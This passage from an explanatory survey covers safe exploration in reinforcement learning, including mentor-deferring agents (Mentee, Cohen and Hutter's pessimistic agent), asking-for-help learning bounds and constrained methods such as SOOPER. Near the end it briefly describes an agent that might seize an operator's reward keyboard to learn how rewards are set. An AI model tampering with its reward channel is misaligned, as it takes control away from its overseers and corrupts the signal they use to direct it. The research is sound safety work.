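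The first extends Thompson sampling from single levers to whole environments. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cut-off of 1%, it follows each policy for 459 steps. The true environment never loses all its probability, so the agent keeps drawing it. The agent also keeps drawing false environments in which it would do better, and follows their policies until the results contradict them.

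Leike and colleagues proved that this agent's expected gap tends to 0, which they call optimality *in mean*. They also gave an example in which it keeps committing to mistaken plans forever, so it is not strongly optimal. Cohen and colleagues describe it as weakly optimal, although the 2016 paper they cite leaves that question open. This makes little difference to the conclusion, because the proof for weak optimality also works for optimality in mean. A context that takes up a fixed share of the agent's steps would keep the expected gap from tending to 0 as well.

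BayesExp and Inq explore in order to change their beliefs. If w is the probability of each environment before a trial and w′ its probability afterwards, the *information gain* is the sum over all environments of

w′ log(w′ / w)

An agent that gives two hypotheses equal probability gains 1 bit of information from a trial that reveals which is true. If it is already 99% sure of one, the expected gain is only about 0.08 bits. Both agents start with finite uncertainty, so they can learn only a finite amount, and they explore less often over time. But the formula counts discovering a disaster the same as discovering a reward.

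*AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2017) describes BayesExp as an agent that normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy and calculates how much it could learn by exploring for a full effective horizon. When that amount exceeds a threshold, it explores for the whole horizon. The threshold falls towards 0 over time, so BayesExp never permanently stops exploring. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, it is weakly optimal if its horizon does not grow too fast.

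Inq, short for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner", comes from the 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues. It considers exploratory "expeditions" of every length, each planned to yield as much information as possible. At each step, its probability of following a particular expedition of m steps is proportional to the expected information gain, up to a maximum of 1/(m²(m + 1)). It never commits to finishing an expedition, so to complete one it has to choose it again at each step. For a ten-step expedition, the maximum is 1 in 1,100 per step, so the chance of completing it through these choices alone is at most about 1 in 2.6 × 10³⁰.

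Because Inq randomises in this way, its chance of exploring on any given step tends to 0, though it never stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no deterministic agent could be strongly optimal. Inq is strongly optimal as long as its effective horizon stays bounded, which holds for any constant discount factor below 1.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor, either a person or a trusted policy, choose its actions. Mentee assigns probabilities to possible environments and to the policies the mentor might be following. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn about both if the mentor acted for the next m steps, for every length m. The higher these estimates are, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. When it doesn't defer, it follows the policy with the highest expected reward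 under its current beliefs.

The mentor needs to be safe but doesn't need to be good at the task. Cohen and colleagues suggest a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery. If the mentor can recognise dangerous actions as the agent is about to take them, Cohen and colleagues would rather have the mentor block those actions. But they think that in complex environments, a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and can't tell that they are dangerous. Mentee's explorations would then avoid those sequences too.

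Mentee has two guarantees, provided that its effective horizon is bounded and that it gave the true environment and the mentor's true policy some probability at the start. With probability 1, its chance of deferring tends to 0, and

lim inf (V_Mentee(h) − V_mentor(h)) ≥ 0

so in the long run its policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's. The first result follows because Mentee has only a finite amount to learn. If its chance of deferring stayed above some level, it would gain unlimited information. As that chance tends to 0, its predictions about what would happen under the mentor's policy become accurate. If the mentor's policy were worth more than its own, Mentee would eventually predict this and change its behavior.

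Neither guarantee makes Mentee safe overall. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it might generalise badly and destroy itself while exploiting. The second guarantee also shares a weakness with asymptotic optimality, because it compares Mentee with the mentor starting from wherever Mentee is. If Mentee has already driven into the canal, a mentor who took over there would do no better, so the guarantee would still hold.

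Mentee also does some of the exploring itself. When it is not deferring to the mentor, it acts as a Bayes-optimal agent, so it tries any unfamiliar action that it expects to be worth the risk. The mentor takes over only the additional exploration that the guarantee requires.

### A grid with permanent traps

To test Mentee, Cohen and colleagues put it in a simulated 10-by-10 grid containing walls, reward dispensers and traps. Each dispenser is at least five moves from the start and gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 at each step. An agent that enters a trap receives −30 at every step forever. Each cell contains a trap with probability 0.2, so an agent that entered ten cells at random would have an 11% chance of avoiding every trap.

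The other agents were Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq. In the 2019 tests, which used grids without traps, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and, on a larger grid, better than Thompson sampling. All the agents used a discount factor of 0.99, looked six steps ahead, and chose their moves with 1,200 samples of a tree search similar to UCT. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

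Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than the three exploring agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 6.7% of its steps, and its deferrals declined slowly. Deferring reduced its reward somewhat, because the mentor sometimes led it away from a dispenser and it took a while to return.

The result shows that the method can work, but the comparison was uneven. Mentee could get help from a mentor that knew where every trap was, while the other agents had no such help. The mentor otherwise moved at random, so it was easy to beat. The test also left out a plain Bayes-optimal agent, which would have shown how much of Mentee's safety came from the mentor and how much from its ordinary planning.

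Its ordinary planning probably contributed a lot. At the start, every agent considered an unknown cell equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. The expected reward per step for entering such a cell and staying there is

0.25 × 0.75 − 0.25 × 30 ≈ −7.3

so an agent that maximises expected reward has a strong reason to keep out. If a trap had cost only 0.5 per step, the result would have been positive, and Mentee might have entered unknown cells without waiting for the mentor. The experiment therefore did little to test the case that the guarantees leave open, in which exploitation itself leads the agent into danger.

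### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem gives no time scale. Suppose that a dangerous action is always available, that the agent takes it with probability 1/t at step t, and that each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent. Destruction is certain in the long run, but the chance that it happens within the first million steps is only about 13%. The chance reaches 50% after about 10³⁰ steps, which would take more than a million times the age of the universe at a million steps per second. The theorem applies equally to an agent that explores more, or takes greater risks, and could destroy itself on its first day.

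"Incapacitated" also covers some harmless outcomes. If the city builds a solid wall along the canal, the robot's fall becomes inaccessible, but the robot loses nothing of value. Cohen and colleagues accept that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. They argue that the word fits an advanced agent in the real world, where ordinary objects can be dangerous. For example, a patient in a mental hospital who is denied a pen because it could serve as a weapon has lost far more than the means of self-harm.

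The formal definition is broader still. If the robot is better protected each time it returns to the canal, so that the greatest risk it could take there halves from 1% to 0.5%, then to 0.25% and so on, the risk eventually drops below any fixed positive ε, and the fall counts as inaccessible. The total risk over all those visits never exceeds 2%. The theorem therefore allows for designers who keep reducing the danger faster than the agent can exploit it, although someone has to identify the danger first.

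No real system has the guarantee the theorem assumes. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* shows that no computable agent can be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, even in the weak sense. The three agents in the grid were approximations that considered only a small set of possible worlds. The proof also requires the agent to allow for the second world, in which the tenth crossing brings unlimited reward. If the designers exclude such worlds, the agent no longer has to try everything.

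A commenter on Cohen's LessWrong post about the paper, *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, similarly objected that an agent that must do well in any possible universe has to allow for the laws of physics changing tomorrow, while a person can be confident that they won't. Cohen agreed about physics but replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

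The practical rules UCB1 and epsilon-greedy with a constant ε lack the guarantee but still keep trying every listed action, so the second half of the proof applies to them directly.

Cohen and colleagues say the result matters mainly because it covers every computable environment, which they think makes safe exploration a fundamental problem. If it covered only simple environments with a fixed list of states, one could hope that better AI would remove the difficulty, as it might remove crashes by self-driving cars. They add that methods assuming an ergodic world may fail catastrophically in the real one, because the assumption rules out permanent failure. They argue that researchers therefore need a different definition of success, and they suggest Mentee's guarantees.

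Wei Dai, another commenter, asked why the conclusion was not to build Bayes-optimal agents, which may stop exploring. Cohen answered that how such an agent balances learning and safety depends on its prior, and that this balance is not necessarily the right one. He would therefore still give the agent a mentor where one is available.

Later work tries to make the agent depend less on its prior. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests agents that choose between two levers in a world that may be safe or risky. The Bayesian agents need a probability that the world is risky, and the experiments vary how far that probability is from the truth. The infra-Bayesian agent uses no such probability and chooses the lever with the best guaranteed value across both kinds of world. Its designers must still list the risky world as a possibility,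 which is hard to do in an open environment.

Cohen is blunter than the paper. He thinks exploration isn't safe, and that an agent should leave it to a person or another trusted party. Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for a newsletter on AI alignment, agreed that an agent which must never cause a disaster needs a mentor who already knows how to avoid one. But he thought some exploration can be safe. For example, he tries unfamiliar foods without knowing whether he will like them, because he is confident they won't poison him. He can be confident because he already knows a lot about which foods are poisonous, and he did not have to learn it by eating them.

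## Agents that distrust new actions and ask a mentor

When Mentee acts for itself, it still tries any unfamiliar action that looks worth the risk on average. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that instead judges each plan by the worst result it considers plausible, so a plan with unpredictable consequences usually looks bad. The agent relies on a mentor to find out whether such plans are good.

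### The pessimistic agent

The agent starts with a list of world-models, gives each one a probability, and updates these probabilities as it acts. Before each step, it picks models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. It scores each policy by the lowest value the policy has in any of the picked models, then follows the policy with the highest score. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic.

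Suppose a robot assigns 90% probability to one model and 10% to another. An action it has never taken, such as using an underpass, gives a reward of 1 in the first model and 0 in the second. A known action gives a reward of 0.6 in both.

| β | Models considered | Worst result of the new action | Worst result of the known action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | the 90% model | 1 | 0.6 | new action |
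| 0.95 | both models | 0 | 0.6 | known action |

An agent that compared averages would take the new action, which pays 0.9 on average.

The choice switches at β = 0.9. Below that, the robot ignores the 10% model, so a mildly pessimistic agent can take more risks than one that compares averages. If the underpass yielded only 0.65 in the 90% model, its average would be 0.585, less than the 0.6 from the known action, but an agent with β = 0.85 would still take it. This kind of pessimism makes an agent reliably cautious only if β is close to 1.

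### When it asks

The agent also has beliefs about what the mentor would do. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to its beliefs, and calculates X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world. It compares X with Y, the pessimistic value of its own best policy. It hands the step to the mentor if

X > Y + Z

where Z is a random positive number, or if Y is 0.

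In the example with β = 0.95, Y is 0.6. Suppose the robot assigns a 50% chance to the mentor using the underpass, and Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. On 45% of its steps, the robot draws the favorable world together with a mentor who uses the underpass. X is then 1, and Z is small enough for the robot to ask in a fifth of those cases, so it asks on 9% of its steps. If the mentor uses the underpass and earns 1, this refutes the 10% model and the robot can use the underpass alone. If the mentor keeps to the street every time, the robot comes to expect this and asks less and less.

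Cohen and Hutter prove nearly the same two guarantees as for Mentee. The chance that the agent asks the mentor tends to 0, and in the long run the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's. Both policies are again compared starting from the agent's current situation.

### Respecting precedent

The main safety result concerns *unprecedented events*. An event here is anything a program could detect from the history so far and the action the agent is about to take, such as driving onto ice. If an event has not happened yet, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. Either the mentor causes it first or it never happens. The probability that this holds for the agent's whole lifetime is at least

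1 − (1 − β) / w

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to a particular imaginary world. This world is identical to the real one until the event happens, and every reward after that is 0.

The proof reverses the argument behind the "try everything" lemma, in which the possibility of a permanent reward forced the agent to keep crossing the ice. Now the robot cannot rule out an imaginary world in which the first crossing ends all reward. While it stays off the ice, it would observe exactly the same things in that world as in the real one, so no evidence changes their relative probabilities. If β is high enough, the imaginary world stays among the models the robot considers, and crossing has a pessimistic value of 0. The robot then prefers any plan with a value above 0, and if there is none, it asks the mentor. An agent with a dogmatic prior faces the same threat but has to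 place most of its belief in the punishing world, whereas the pessimistic agent responds to the threat even when it thinks that world very unlikely.

The result is probable, not certain, because misleading observations could make the real world look so unlikely that the agent stops considering it, and the imaginary world along with it.

Designers do not have to describe the harmful event or even think of it. But the agent's list of models must contain the real environment, along with every other world that a program can simulate within chosen limits on time and memory. A program must also be able to check whether the event has happened, within similar limits. The agent's actual rewards must stay above some small positive number, so that it seldom runs out of plans with a positive value. The designers also have to trust the mentor not to cause the harm first, because the guarantee for an event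 no longer applies once the event has happened.

The probability w can be tiny. If it is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 for the formula to give 99% confidence. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone for a while at the start. If this raises the probability of the real world from 0.1% to 50%, the probability of the imaginary world also rises five-hundredfold, and β = 0.999995 is enough.

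With that setting, at most 2,000 imaginary worlds can have enough weight for 99% confidence, since the probabilities of all worlds add up to no more than 1. If the prior favors simple programs, these worlds will mostly involve events with short descriptions. The limit helps keep the agent from freezing. Every moment is new in some way (the robot has never carried this parcel past this lamppost at 10:42), but most descriptions of what makes a moment new are too long to have much weight.

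Nobody could run this agent in a realistic environment. Cohen and Hutter give an approximate algorithm that examines every possible future up to the point where discounting makes later rewards negligible. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cut-off of 1%, it has to look 459 steps ahead. Even with only two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, that means 8⁴⁵⁹ futures, or about 10⁴¹⁴. They say the agent is tractable only with very simple models, and hope that approximations that need less computation will keep some of its caution.

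### A mentor who tosses a coin

The pessimistic agent does not simply copy its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin. The heads action gives a reward of 1 and the tails action gives 0.5. However high β is, the agent chooses the heads action more than half the time in the long run.

An observer testing whether the coin was fair would eventually become 99% sure that it was not, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice. Reaching that certainty is an unprecedented event, so with a high enough β the agent will probably not make the toss that causes it. Together, the two results imply that the mentor nearly always makes the toss that convinces the observer, although the agent causes the drift towards heads. An agent can therefore create a situation in which an ordinary-looking action by its mentor completes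 something new.

### A penalty the agent has never seen

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get similar caution from a simpler design. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. The agent maximises its average reward as usual. After a long run of good results, it considers −L very unlikely if it carries on as before. It is less sure of this in a novel situation, where even a small chance of −L can outweigh anything it might gain.

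Suppose that the robot's routine is worth 0.6. A new scheme is worth 1, except that with probability p it leads to −L forever. The scheme looks better only if

p < 0.4 / (1 + L)

With L = 100, the robot refuses any scheme with more than a 0.4% chance of the bad outcome. If the worst reward it allowed for were 0, it would accept up to a 40% chance.

A mentor takes over whenever the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less. Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn what they know, and these stretches grow longer but begin less and less often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor, and that the number of steps on which it falls clearly short grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps. The 2020 agent had a single mentor and no such bound. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the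 agent's own reward-seeking policy is never the first to trigger a sufficiently simple condition that a program can check.

The novelty of a moment is measured here by the length of the shortest program that reads the history and stops at exactly that moment. The shorter the program, the more novel the moment. For example, a robot's first trip across ice takes a shorter program to pick out than one ordinary trip among thousands.

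### Payoffs that multiply

All of these agents depend on Bayesian calculations over enormous sets of possible worlds, but the agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not. It faces a series of T situations, and in each one it either picks an action or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff of an action is the probability of getting through that step without a *catastrophe*, meaning any irreparable harm.

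The payoffs from each step are multiplied together because the agent has to survive every step. Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in the situations the agent faces, minus the agent's own chance.

Plaut and colleagues require total regret to approach 0 as the planned number of steps T increases, whereas in a bandit problem total regret may keep growing as long as the average per step shrinks. If the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent runs a risk of 1/T at each step, its total risk stays at about 63% however large T is. With a risk of 1/T^1.5 per step, the total is about 0.1% when T is a million, and falls further as T grows.

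The agent never observes its payoffs, since in reality people see whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. To apply an answer elsewhere, it needs *local generalization*, the assumption that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation adds little risk. If m(s) is the mentor's action in situation s, and μ(s, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there, the assumption is that

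|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ λ × distance between s and s′

for some constant λ. If λ is 0.01 per degree of temperature and the robot copies what its mentor did on a day two degrees warmer, it adds at most two percentage points of risk.

### Situations too varied to learn

Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalization alone does not keep an agent safe if its questions make up a vanishing share of its steps. In the worst case, its regret tends to 1, which means it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that its mentor was certain to avoid.

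In a numerical example of their construction, a situation is a point between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other carries a risk that rises from 0 at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. Which action is safe is random. The agent meets a million random situations and asks 1,000 questions, so there are at least 9,000 sections where it never asks, and in those it guesses wrong about half the time. That makes about 450,000 wrong guesses with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of survival is e^(−11.25), or about 1 in 77,000.

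One question in each section would be enough here, but an agent that asked 10,000 questions could face a version with more, smaller sections. In the proof, the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps, T. If there were as many sections as steps, each wrong guess would carry too little risk for catastrophe to become nearly certain.

This is a worst case, in which knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help predict the safe action in the next. A real mentor's choices usually follow some pattern.

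### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *Littlestone dimension*, the largest number of mistakes that an adversary who picks the situations can force on the best possible learner. If it is finite, the agent can cope with any series of situations. Another measure is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class includes every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation. If the VC dimension is finite but the Littlestone dimension is not, the situations also have to be random enough not to concentrate in a few places.

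For example, the set of rules "use the canal path if the temperature is above x", for every possible x, has a VC dimension of 1. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep choosing temperatures closer and closer to the mentor's threshold.

The agent gives each candidate policy a weight. At randomly chosen steps, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently. At the other steps, it draws a policy in proportion to the weights. It takes that policy's action if the mentor chose the same action in a sufficiently similar stored situation. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and stores the answer. The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the similarity test limits the risk of each mistake.

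Under these assumptions, both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks tend to 0 as T grows. But because the agent ignores rewards, it can become nearly as safe as its mentor but, unlike the pessimistic agent in the coin example, cannot learn that it could do better.

### When one mistake changes everything that follows

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor in the same situations, so it does not count the harm an agent does to itself by getting into situations the mentor would have avoided. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left this as an open problem, which they answered in 2025 with Juan Liévano-Karim in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. In that paper, the agent and the mentor start in the same place but then act separately. If the agent falls into the canal on the first day while the mentor keeps to the street, the agent's regret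 includes everything the mentor earns afterwards.

The proof adapts an ordinary learner that solves an easier problem, in which it sees the mentor's action after every step. The modified learner asks the mentor with probability k/T at each step and trains only on the answers, which multiplies the upper bound on its number of mistakes by T/k. The similarity test then limits the risk of each mistake.

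The last step shows that low total risk leads to high reward. Here local generalization means that copying the mentor from a nearby state barely changes the probabilities of where the agent goes next. If these changes add up to δ over the whole run, the probabilities of the agent's and the mentor's paths differ by at most about δ. Taking a different path can lose at most the reward from all T steps, so the agent loses at most about δT in total, or δ per step.

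A rough example has states described by one number between 0 and 1, λ = 1, T = 1 million and a policy class with Littlestone dimension 1. With the paper's settings, the agent treats states within 0.001 of each other as similar and asks roughly 31,600 questions at random, on about 3% of its steps. It also asks some questions in unfamiliar states. On average, it makes at most about 32 mistakes, each adding at most 0.001 to the risk, so together they add at most about three percentage points.

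Earlier guarantees of this kind, by Maillard and colleagues (2019) and Kosoy (2019), required a finite number of states. The new guarantee allows infinitely many, but the number of questions rises steeply with the number of measurements needed to describe a state. The table is calculated from the paper's formula, leaving out constant factors.

| Measurements per state | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed before the share falls to 1% |
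|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

A single camera image contains many thousands of measurements. According to the paper, the algorithm is not ready for practical use, but earlier examples from the mentor could considerably reduce the number of questions it asks.

### Slow mentors, or none

In all these designs the agent asks for help less often over time, but the decline can be very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem uses a fixed schedule for the random handovers. Under that schedule, with γ = 0.99, a mentor would be in control about 70% of the time after a million steps, 26% after a billion and 4% after a trillion. A different schedule might do better in practice, but the theorem would not cover it.

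A human mentor cannot keep up with a robot that chooses ten actions a second. Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor to be a program whose policy is known to be safe, which solves the speed problem. Someone then has to establish that the program is safe, including in the unusual situations where the agent is most likely to need it.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent with no human supervisor, because they argue that supervising every deployed system may be impractical. In each situation the agent can either follow an existing policy or do nothing. Doing nothing always gives a reward of 0, while following the policy gives at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume that the policy does well in the most familiar situation and that its reward changes gradually with distance from there. The agent uses the policy only within a trusted region, and stops using it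 where the results show that it does harm. If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the agent's average regret tends to 0.

Liaw and Plaut also prove that such an agent must be cautious from the start. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always tries the policy on its first step can have an infinite expected loss. Caution does not help if every situation is far from familiar, because trying the policy even once may be disastrous, while never trying it may give up a reward of 1 at every step.

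The method works only if doing nothing is harmless. A delivery robot can usually stop safely on the pavement, but a car that stops in the middle of a motorway creates a new danger.

### Dangers the mentor does not recognise

As Mentee's designers pointed out, a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, so being able to block actions is not enough. Cohen and Hutter, like Ebtekar and Cohen, therefore have the mentor choose an action instead of judging the agent's choice. The mentor then only needs to know one safe action, without having to identify every unsafe one.

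This answers the objection for any sequence that the mentor would never begin. It is less convincing when the agent begins a sequence and then hands over to the mentor, as in the coin example. A good driver stays safe partly by avoiding skids, and may do badly if handed the wheel in the middle of one. The mentor has to be safe in the situations that the agent reaches, which may differ from those in which people judged the mentor to be safe.

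### Measuring similarity

Local generalization depends on a suitable measure of distance. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped just above 3 mm, two spots with very different risks would be close together under a measure based on size alone.

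Plaut and his co-authors reply that the agent needs only the distance between the present situation and the nearest relevant one it has stored, not a full description of what makes situations alike. They acknowledge that their proof requires this distance to be exact, which amounts to requiring a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody knows how to build one.

The difficulty is greatest when a small change in the situation matters a lot. For example, a robot's mentor might cross a wet footbridge at 2 °C. At −1 °C, the same bridge is covered in ice but may look almost identical to the robot's camera. The robot will not ask for help, because the situation seems familiar. Bayesian agents do not need a measure of distance between situations, but they need far more computation and a prior that gives enough weight to the danger of ice.

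### Useful actions the agent never tries

Pessimism can also make an agent too cautious to be useful. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments in which Gaskett found that planning for the very worst case did more harm than good. Cohen and Hutter's agent ignores the least probable models, so it doesn't plan for a case that extreme, and it can learn from a mentor who tries something new.

They also expect the agent to do better than a human mentor on many tasks. They argue informally that people often overlook patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what they have seen, and that an agent with β = 0.99 could exploit these. But the precedent theorem may require a β much closer to 1, as in the earlier example with β = 0.999995. An agent with a β that high can rely on a pattern only if it is almost completely certain of it, so it will find fewer ways to improve on its mentor.

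Ebtekar and Cohen's agent involves a similar compromise, since a larger L makes it more cautious but weakens the guarantee on its performance. One term in their limit on the agent's total shortfall is 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). With L = 100, this term alone exceeds the largest possible shortfall until T reaches about 2 × 10¹⁴. The agent may learn much faster than that, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

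A pessimistic agent avoids some actions that its designers would want it to avoid. For example, an operator might type in the agent's rewards on a keyboard. The agent may consider two models that fit its experience equally well, one in which reward depends on the operator's satisfaction and one in which it depends on whatever number is typed. An agent that maximises its average reward across models might seize the keyboard to find out which is right. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a pessimistic agent would not, because seizing the keyboard would bring little reward under the model in which the operator's satisfaction matters. They present this argument as a motivation for pessimism, not as a proof.

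The same caution can also keep the robot from discovering harmless actions that would help it. Suppose the underpass would save ten minutes on every delivery. If the mentor never uses it and the robot still considers a model in which taking it ends in disaster, the robot will keep taking the street.

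## Learning to control machines within safety limits

Agents that defer to a mentor don't need a description of harm, but most require too much computation to run on a real machine. Engineers who train robots usually start with a narrower problem, in which they specify in advance which outcomes count as harm and how much they will accept. The robot may then try unfamiliar actions as long as it stays within that limit.

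Amodei, Olah and colleagues included the general problem, safe exploration, among the five research topics they proposed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Their example was a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They noted that engineers can often rule out such actions by hand. For instance, a helicopter's software can switch to a fixed collision-avoidance routine whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the engineers know all of them, which is less likely when a system does more complex work with less supervision.

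### A limit on average cost

The standard mathematical form of this problem is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The constrained version adds a *cost*, a second number that measures harm at each step. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

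E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps, E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and d is the *safety budget*.

If designers instead subtracted the cost from the reward, a large enough reward would make up for any amount of harm. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to keep cost and reward separate. A separate budget rules out any policy whose expected cost exceeds d, however large its reward.

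A budget for average cost can still permit a rare disaster. Suppose that scraping a kerb costs the delivery robot 1 unit, knocking down a pedestrian costs 1,000, and the budget is 1 unit per trip. One policy scrapes a kerb on every trip. Another never touches a kerb but knocks down a pedestrian on one trip in 1,000. Ignoring discounting, both policies have an average cost of 1, which is within the budget. If the second is slightly faster, the robot should choose it by this rule. A hundred robots that each make ten trips a day would knock down about one pedestrian a day.

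A budget of d allows an event that costs C to happen in up to d/C of episodes. The designers could set the cost of hitting a pedestrian at a million units, which would lower the permitted rate to one trip in a million. They would then have to estimate an average cost that depends almost entirely on an event they will hardly ever see. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues estimate average costs from batches of 128 episodes. A batch that size has only a 1.3% chance of including an event that happens in one episode in 10,000.

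Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, object that a guarantee about averages is not enough when a single violation can do damage. They require that, with high probability, every state the agent visits during the whole run is safe. So far, this stricter condition has been easier to guarantee in small, simple environments than on fast machines.

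### Optimism about reward, pessimism about safety

In both approaches, the agent learns a model of its environment that includes a range of uncertainty around each prediction. When it estimates reward, it uses the favorable end of the range, as UCB1 does, which leads it to try actions it has little data on. When it estimates harm, it uses the unfavorable end and rules out any action that might exceed the limit. If no new action passes this test, the agent returns to behavior already known to be safe.

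Much of the early work used *Gaussian processes*, a statistical method that predicts a quantity at untested points and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The uncertainty is small near measured points and grows with distance from them. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, uses these predictions to tune systems without testing any setting that might be unsafe. It starts from a few settings known to be safe, measures the results, and adds a neighboring setting once even the worst plausible result predicted for it is acceptable.

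SafeOpt can switch directly to any setting it has certified, but a robot has to pass through the places in between. It cannot safely reach a safe place if the only way there crosses a dangerous one, and it may get stuck there if there is no safe way out. Later methods therefore require each new state to be reachable from the known safe area and to have a safe route back. SNO-MDP, published in 2020, first explores the safe area in this way and then collects reward within it. The computing time of these methods grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long to process.

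### How SOOPER explores

Wendl and colleagues at ETH Zurich apply the pattern to larger problems with an algorithm called SOOPER ("Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL", where RL stands for reinforcement learning). The agent starts with a *fallback policy*, which is cautious and not very good at the task but known to keep the average cost within the budget. Engineers can train one in a simulator or from records of earlier driving. The agent then repeats three stages in every episode.

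In the first stage it acts in the real environment. A newer, more ambitious policy proposes each action. Before the agent carries it out, the algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of what would follow if the agent took this action and then used the fallback policy from the next step on. The action goes ahead only if

cost so far + γᵗ × Q(s, a) < d

where t is the number of steps so far, s the current state, a the proposed action and Q the pessimistic estimate. Otherwise, the fallback policy chooses the action.

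Suppose the budget is 10, the robot has already incurred a cost of 3, and it is early enough in the episode to ignore discounting. The robot proposes to turn onto the canal path. The model predicts a further cost of 2 for making the turn and then driving on cautiously, and adds 4 for uncertainty about the path. The total is 9, so the robot makes the turn. If the addition for uncertainty were 6, the total would be 11 and the fallback policy would keep the robot on the street. The agent can therefore go to places that the fallback policy would avoid, but only if the estimated total cost, including what follows after it hands over control, stays within the budget.

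In the second stage, the agent uses the new data to update its model, a group of neural networks that each predict the next state. The model counts as uncertain where the networks disagree. The algorithm obtains Q by adding this uncertainty, multiplied by a weight λ, to the predicted cost of each step, so it doesn't have to search every plausible model for the worst one.

In the third stage, the agent improves its ambitious policy by practicing inside the learned model, where a crash does no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the policy proposes an action that would trigger the fallback, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that the fallback policy would have earned from there. If that estimate is 30 and the agent finds a route that earns 40 and stays within the budget, it learns to take that route. In the experiments, the agent relied on the fallback policy less and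 less as training went on.

In these simulated episodes, the agent also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Like the novelty bonuses in *Montezuma's Revenge*, this can attract it to dangerous places, but in the real environment the cost check applies before every action. The bonus also helps the agent find better policies. At first, the agent may be unable to prove that the best policy is safe, and the data it needs to do so may lie somewhere with little reward. Earlier algorithms explored for a while without regard to reward to find such data, while SOOPER pursues reward and exploration together from the start.

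### What the theorems guarantee

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, including the first. The parameter δ is the chance that the learned model's ranges of uncertainty fail to contain the truth. A second theorem limits total regret over N episodes, compared with the best policy that respects the budget, to a constant times

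Γ^(7/2) × √N

where Γ measures how much the agent could possibly learn about the environment from that many episodes. If Γ grows slowly enough, the average regret per episode tends to 0.

The second theorem is little help in estimating how long this takes. For very smooth dynamics with nine inputs (a small race car has seven measurements and two controls), a standard estimate of Γ is the tenth power of ln N. Without constant factors, the limit would fall below the trivial limit for an agent that learns nothing only after about 10¹⁸⁴ episodes. In the experiments, the agent learned in a few hundred episodes or fewer, which is much better evidence of its speed than the theorem.

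The safety theorem has a similar gap. It requires the weight λ to be at least

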